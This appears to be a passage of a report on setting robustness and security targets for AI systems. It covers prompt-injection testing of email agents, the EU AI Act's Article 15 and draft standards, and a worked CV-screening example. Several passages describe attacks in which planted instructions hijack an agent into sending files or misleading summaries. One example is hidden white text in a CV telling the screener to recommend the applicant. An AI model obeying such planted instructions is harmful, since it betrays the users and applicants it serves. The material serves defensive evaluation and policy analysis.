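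*AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded at substantial rates against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attack. But they did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences, because the researchers required every new message to differ from the starting messages. A real attacker can use whichever message works, so a tester should include the old attacks alongside the new ones.

An adaptive search can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's security. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist planted instructions, describes a search program that received no signal it could use to improve its attacks. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks. A supplier could easily report the same outcome as an attack success rate of zero.

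A large number of attacks does not make a test thorough. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, and then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. Against new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, with 19 of 40 tasks compromised at worst, compared with 11 for the other. The difference could be partly chance, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it at least partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few attacks that had already worked.

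The same researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trained agents to check each action against the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against these agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their messages about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. These are again different sets of tasks, so the two figures do not measure how much adaptation alone helped. For the email requirement, the supplier should report how many distinct kinds of attack the team tried and the total number of messages.

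### When nobody is attacking

An email agent can send a file to the wrong person even when no attacker is involved. A calendar may fail to load, an employee may ask the agent to "send it to Anna" when she knows two Annas, or she may word today's request differently from yesterday's. The requirement should state the right behaviour in each case. When the calendar fails, the agent should report the failure and not invent an appointment. When the recipient is unclear, it should ask, at least before doing something it cannot undo.

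A tester can create these disturbances by switching off a tool in a set share of runs, removing a detail from a request, or asking several people to phrase the same request. The share of runs with each disturbance should reflect how often it occurs in use.

CAISI points out that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results, so repetition matters here too. An attacker needs only one success, while an employee needs the agent to work every time. Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 90%. If every run has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time, although it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs. If it instead always completes nine requests out of ten and never completes the tenth, both chances are 90% for a request picked at random.

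A supplier who reported only whether the agent succeeded at least once in eight runs could make an erratic agent look almost perfect. The company could instead test each request five times, with different wording each time, and require the agent to succeed all five times on 90% of requests. If the runs were independent and the requests equally difficult, the agent would need a success rate of about 98% on each run.

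Ordinary failures can be more common than hijacks. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, the original model finished 61.86% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. The retrained version finished 64.95%, so its extra resistance did not come from refusing tasks. Qwen3-4B is small, and a company would probably choose a more capable model, but the company would still have to measure how often that model fails in ordinary use.

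An unreliable agent can also appear more secure than it is, because it may try to obey the attacker and fail. The scoring can add to this effect. In the human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. An agent that sent the stolen files but failed to finish the user's task would have counted as secure. The email requirement counts any forbidden action, whether or not the agent completes the rest of the request.

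### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some security specialists would object that any percentage is the wrong target against an attacker who can keep trying. Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt is low, but an attacker who sent one message to each of a million people whose agents had that rate would succeed about 2,000 times. If the rate were halved, the attacker could get the same result by sending twice as many messages, which costs almost nothing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

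On this view, whoever sets the requirement should assume that an attacker will eventually hijack the agent, and should limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions. The company's mail server could block attachments to anyone the employee has not approved, whatever the agent instructs. The agent could have permission to read files but not delete them. These limits are easier to test than the model because they do not depend on how the model interprets a message.

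*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the nearest experimental support. It tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker, which tried to make models reveal secrets and adapted to their responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to every forbidden action, because checking an answer for a known secret is much easier for a program than judging whether a payment or an email is legitimate.

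Cisco, which sells security products, also argues for protection outside the model. It tested 15 models with hostile prompts from users rather than planted instructions and concluded that no model was safe on its own against repeated attempts, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

Permissions also have drawbacks. *AutoDojo* found that defences built into the surrounding system reduced how much useful work agents completed. If the mail server requires the employee to approve every new recipient, she may start approving them without looking. Permissions also can't stop an agent from doing harm through actions it needs for its job. A hijacked agent could give her a false summary of a contract or send a misleading reply to an approved colleague.

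A company still needs measured rates to assess these remaining risks and to choose a model. Two agents with the same permissions would pose very different risks if 2.3% of attackers succeeded against one within 15 attempts and 94.3% succeeded against the other. Separate rates for each setting can also help the company decide what to allow. Given the figures for Opus 4.6, the company might let the agent work in the coding environment but not operate a computer screen unsupervised.

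Comparisons are less useful as pass marks. Cisco proposes holding back a new model if its results on the most successful attacks worsen by more than three percentage points, and reviewing any model whose attack success rates for single messages and longer conversations differ by more than 15 points. These rules can reveal a problem that an average would hide, but a model would meet them even if it failed 60% of the time on both tests, provided its predecessor had done the same.

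The company can group the forbidden actions in its requirement by how much harm they cause and whether they can be undone. It can require the surrounding software to block the agent every time it tries to delete files, run programs, or send files or login codes to strangers. To test this, an engineer replaces the model with a program that attempts each of these actions in every way the agent's tools permit, and the software passes only if it blocks every attempt. Emailing links to contacts is harder to block because employees often want the agent to do it. The company could keep the 1% limit for that action and let the agent send at most ten such emails a day without approval, so a successful hijack reaches ten people instead of the whole address book.

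## The EU AI Act: a legal duty without numbers

A company that buys an email agent can decide how many hijacks it will tolerate, but European Union law will require some other AI systems to be robust. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024. It is aimed mainly at high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems are either systems for the uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement, or safety components in products that need an outside check under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

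The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment.

### What the provider must achieve

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *Lost in Vagueness* explains that the system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and that the Act sets no metrics or limits for either requirement. Read literally, the two requirements can conflict. For example, a system with a 2% failure rate might already have an appropriate level of robustness, but it would not be as resilient as possible if its provider could halve that rate at great expense.

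According to the Act, good ways of measuring these properties are lacking, and the European Commission is working with outside experts to develop them. Article 15 is more specific about systems that keep learning after they are sold. Their providers must reduce the risk that a system's outputs feed back into its training and bias later results.

Article 9 requires risk management, including testing. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says providers should use tests with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that their measures against each risk work. The brief does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

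The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It does not set a limit on that risk, so a provider has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Errors and attacks under separate headings

"Robustness" has a narrower meaning in Article 15 than in most AI research. The JRC brief describes it as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies where people use the system. It puts attacks under cybersecurity, including inputs designed to mislead a model and data planted in its training set. A foggy photograph would therefore test robustness, and a sticker designed to fool the sign reader would test cybersecurity.

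The division matches the difference between ordinary and adversarial tests, but other documents divide the subject differently. A draft standard on testing neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) counts resistance to adversarial inputs as a form of robustness. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft European standard on cybersecurity, covers the same inputs. A provider could report one set of attack results under both robustness and cybersecurity, or neglect the problem under both by assuming each time that the other covers it.

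Robustness and cybersecurity can also require separate evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms a shortcut for products covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If such a product meets that law's security requirements, authorities will treat it as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements. The shortcut does not apply to robustness. A buyer should check whether the declaration covers attacks on the model as well as ordinary software security.

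### A later start

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for products under Annex I. The amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The requirements of Article 15 did not change.

Some systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model, and the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore still buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed against Article 15. Software rarely stays unchanged for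 that long, so how long a system remains exempt will depend largely on which updates authorities regard as significant.

The amending law also exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who is meant to supply the detail

Lawmakers left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The JRC brief points out that a document containing only guidance cannot have this effect.

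CEN and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

The drafts for Articles 9 and 15 have reached different stages. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, and the cybersecurity draft both went out for comment in May 2026. The standard on robustness is harder to trace. It was to be Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a notice from the Serbian standards institute, lists accuracy and robustness as that part's subject. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a later listing, gives transparency as the subject of Part 2, and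 the two bodies list accuracy as a new Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for Part 2, has the old title but a summary about transparency. The committee has evidently rearranged the series, but these listings do not show which part will cover robustness.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards also addresses robustness, for neural networks. Its second part explains how to prove robustness mathematically. *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, concerns a proposal to adopt that part in Europe.

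| Document | Subject | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | First accuracy and robustness, now transparency | Draft; the German edition carries the date January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project began in August 2026 |
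| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | Published and adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Mathematical proof of robustness | Published in 2023; not adopted in Europe by late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness | Draft of December 2025 |

The European Commission will review each published standard against the Act before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as planned, fewer than 11 months will remain for the Commission to review it and for providers of Annex III systems to apply it. Providers will probably have to choose many of their robustness targets before they know which standard will cover them.

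### What the drafts say about limits

The public sample of the cybersecurity draft lists headings on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red teams and acceptance criteria. These are the right topics for a requirement that includes attackers, but the sample gives no figures. It states that CEN and CENELEC cannot guarantee protection against every attack, and that a provider may use another technique in place of one that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

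The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 gives more detail on setting a target. At the start of a project, the organisation must specify its robustness objectives and how it will measure them. It should also describe the kinds, variety and intensity of disturbances, and justify that description. It must then choose thresholds based on the task, the particular use and existing good practice, and record its reasons. For the main types of test, the draft requires the organisation to set the threshold before the assessment.

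One type of test measures how far performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. Another applies a known disturbance to many inputs and measures the share that cause a failure. For example, it might swap neighbouring letters in sentences and check how often the output changes. A third estimates the probability that the system will break a stated rule. The system passes each test if the measured value is below the threshold.

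The draft offers some protection against misleading averages. Testers must examine each disturbance separately where possible, test meaningful combinations, and compare the results for each part of the operating conditions with that part's own threshold. If they split the data into groups, they must justify the split so that it doesn't skew the result. After release, the organisation must regularly collect fresh data and apply the same thresholds to it.

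An organisation that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, taking the system's baseline performance into account. It could then choose a threshold that the system already meets. The pass rule also compares the measured value with the threshold without requiring a confidence bound, so a system can pass by luck.

### The argument for standards tied to a use

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Roberta Tamponi and three colleagues argue that standards written for every kind of AI leave providers too much freedom to decide how robust their systems must be. For example, an instruction to be robust to "dissimilar inputs" doesn't specify "robustness of what" or "robustness to what".

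What to protect depends on which error does more harm. A filter that selects safe videos for children should exclude harmful ones even if it also excludes many acceptable ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. A standard that required both systems to maintain "accuracy" would give the two types of error equal weight.

The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The researchers compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer network against six kinds of attack, each at several strengths. The other trained a network to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. The two teams measured robustness to different disturbances, although their tasks were similar.

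The comparison shows how freely teams choose their tests, but it does not show that each choice suited the tool's use. A kidney cancer tool will also be used on data from patients and laboratories unlike those in its training data, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray. A good standard might require both teams to consider both unfamiliar data and tampering, and a general standard could do this.

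The researchers criticise the standards programme more strongly. The Commission requested verifiable technical specifications and a range of options that providers can assess in light of a system's purpose. The researchers found that the published and planned standards on robustness dealt almost entirely with neural networks and contained little about particular fields. A provider whose product uses decision trees, for example, would get little help from the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

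They propose several layers:

- General standards would set shared terms, principles and the minimum evidence a provider must supply.
- Standards for each field, such as health care or employment, would identify its typical risks and disturbances at each stage of development.
- European standards bodies would maintain a public collection of recommended tests, and providers could suggest new ones and report what went wrong.
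- The collection would also point providers to suitable benchmarks and to regulatory sandboxes, in which national authorities supervise tests in realistic conditions.

The collection could help with attacks, which change faster than standards bodies can revise a standard. But providers would have reason to recommend tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to judge their suggestions. The proposal also asks for an "exhaustive" list of disturbances in each field, although the researchers concede that identifying every risk is unrealistic. Nobody has tried the scheme yet. Even if it worked, a provider would still have to decide how many failures to allow, unless the standard for its field gave a figure.

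### The argument for general rules

The JRC brief defends general standards on the grounds that it may not be possible to prescribe how to measure robustness, or to fix accuracy metrics and thresholds, for every high-risk system. It says a standard should instead tell providers how to choose metrics and thresholds and how to show that their choice suits the intended use and its risks. The brief also warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract.

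A law that set a single failure rate for all AI systems would be too strict for some products or too lenient for others. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, may miss a pedestrian in up to 7% of images, and FIDO lets face recognition software accept up to 7% of attempts with a fake. The same rate has different consequences in the two cases. One missed pedestrian may not matter, because SMIRK's camera soon takes another image, but one accepted fake lets an impostor into an account.

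Providers also know things that lawmakers don't, such as which inputs their customers send, which errors a person can correct, and what a better model would cost. A figure fixed in the law might also be out of date before it applied.

Knowledge does not guarantee a strict target, however. A provider that sets a strict target pays for the extra testing and may have to delay its product, while other people suffer most of the harm from a lax one. In FIDO's programme, FIDO sets the limits and a laboratory runs the tests. Under the AI Act, the provider often does both. The amending law lists the kinds of system that outside assessors can apply to check, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric ones. The maker of a recruitment tool will therefore presumably assess its own product.

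General standards could reduce this conflict of interest without setting a failure rate. They could require a stated confidence level, test data that developers have not used before, separate results for each disturbance, and a record of every failed attempt. These rules could apply both to products that analyse X-rays and to products that screen job applications. A standard could also require the provider to derive its threshold from the harm a failure could cause and to publish the calculation.

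### Working through a tool that screens CVs

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs for accounting jobs in Germany. The software sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject" piles, and a recruiter reads only the "interview" pile. The figures in this example are invented. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields, so the December 2027 date applies.

The provider has limited freedom in choosing which harm to put first. The JRC brief stresses that standards under the Act must deal with risks to individuals, not with the aims of the organisation using the system. The provider therefore has to consider the qualified applicant who loses a chance of a job, so wrongful rejection becomes the main error. An employer would want to limit a different error, sending unsuitable people to interview, because that is mainly how the tool loses it money.

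The ordinary disturbances include typing errors, scanned pages and two-column layouts. The provider can find them by examining past applications and asking recruiters which CVs cause trouble. It should also decide what lies outside the operating conditions. Results for accountants are weak evidence of how well the tool will work for nursing jobs.

An applicant might also hide a sentence in white text telling the software to recommend them. The cybersecurity draft calls this indirect prompt injection. If it works, the applicant may get an interview that would otherwise have gone to someone better qualified.

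A third kind of change is harder to classify. An applicant may visibly repeat phrases from the job advertisement after reading online that screening software scores them highly. This is not an ordinary error, because the applicant is trying to influence the result. But the cybersecurity draft covers attempts by unauthorised third parties, and applicants are entitled to word their own CVs. The provider should name this case in its requirement so that it isn't left out of both headings.

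| Step | What the Act settles | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Employment is a high-risk field | Accounting jobs in Germany |
| Harm | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights count | How serious a lost interview is |
| Error | Nothing specific | Rejecting a qualified applicant |
| Disturbances | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, and attacks | Typing errors, scans, layouts, hidden instructions, copied phrases |
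| Metric | Testing needs suitable metrics | The rise in wrongful rejections |
| Threshold | The level must be appropriate | Two percentage points |
| Evidence | The provider must document compliance | Number of CVs, confidence level and pass rule |

To justify the threshold, the provider can start with the number of people affected. If 10,000 qualified applicants a year send scanned CVs, a rise of two percentage points in the wrongful rejection rate means 200 more wrongful rejections. The provider could then ask recruiters to judge the same CVs scanned and unscanned. If the recruiters' rate also rises by two points on scans, the threshold would allow the software the same rise as people, much as Hu and colleagues propose for images.

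That comparison can be too generous to the software. Ten recruiters at ten firms will make different mistakes, so a qualified applicant whom each wrongly rejects 7% of the time will almost certainly get past at least one of them. If all ten firms use the same tool and it always misreads the same layout, 7% of qualified applicants could be rejected by all ten. The provider could set a stricter limit, or have the tool detect scans it cannot read reliably and pass them to a recruiter. Under the ISO/IEC draft, such a handover counts as a way to achieve robustness, and the test would then measure how reliably the tool detects those scans.

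The finished requirement might read:

> The tool shall sort applications for accounting jobs in Germany. It shall reject at most 7% of the applicants whom two experienced recruiters both judge qualified when the CV is a clean text file. That rate shall rise by at most two percentage points for scanned pages, for two-column layouts, for typing errors in up to 2% of words, and for each combination of these. Adding hidden instructions or copied phrases shall move an applicant from the "reject" pile to the "interview" pile in at most 1% of cases when the applicant knows which model the tool uses and sends up to five versions of a CV. The provider shall show with 95% confidence that the tool meets each limit.

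To test the last limit, an attack team could alter the CVs of 299 unqualified applicants whom the tool rejects, as with the 299 road signs. The tool would pass if it still rejected every one.

The test of scanned pages shows how much depends on the provider's choices. The provider takes the CVs of 1,000 qualified applicants and runs each through the tool as a clean file and as a scan:

| Result for the same applicant | Number |
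|---|---|
| Accepted both times | 909 |
| Rejected both times | 21 |
| Accepted as a clean file, rejected as a scan | 41 |
| Rejected as a clean file, accepted as a scan | 29 |

The tool wrongly rejects 50 clean files and 62 scans, a rise of 1.2 points. Under the pass rule in the ISO/IEC draft, it meets the two-point limit. The sample leaves some uncertainty, however. With b applicants who lose their place, c who gain one and n applicants in all, an approximate upper bound on the rise at 95% confidence is

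(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For these results, the bound is about 2.6 points, so the tool fails the requirement as written. If the rates stayed the same, the provider would need about 3,000 applicants to bring the bound down to two points.

A provider could also have measured stability, the share of decisions that stay the same. The scan changed the decision for 70 of the 1,000 applicants, or 7%, so the tool would fail a limit of 5% on changed decisions. In the first measure, the 29 applicants who gained from the scan partly cancel out the 41 who lost, even though those 41 are still worse off. The Act does not specify which measure to use.

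The tool's later training also needs a test. If the tool learns from the people whom employers hire, the new data won't reveal which applicants it wrongly rejected, because they never reach an interview. Article 15's rule on feedback covers this problem. The provider could send recruiters a random sample of rejected CVs each month and add their judgements to the training data. For networks that keep learning, the ISO/IEC draft requires tests on both the old and the new data, which would show whether an update had made the tool worse at reading scans.

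An authority that inspects the provider's documents can check whether the provider followed its own pass rule. To challenge the two-point limit, the authority would have to argue that 200 more wrongful rejections a year is not an appropriate level, and the Act gives no figure to support that argument.
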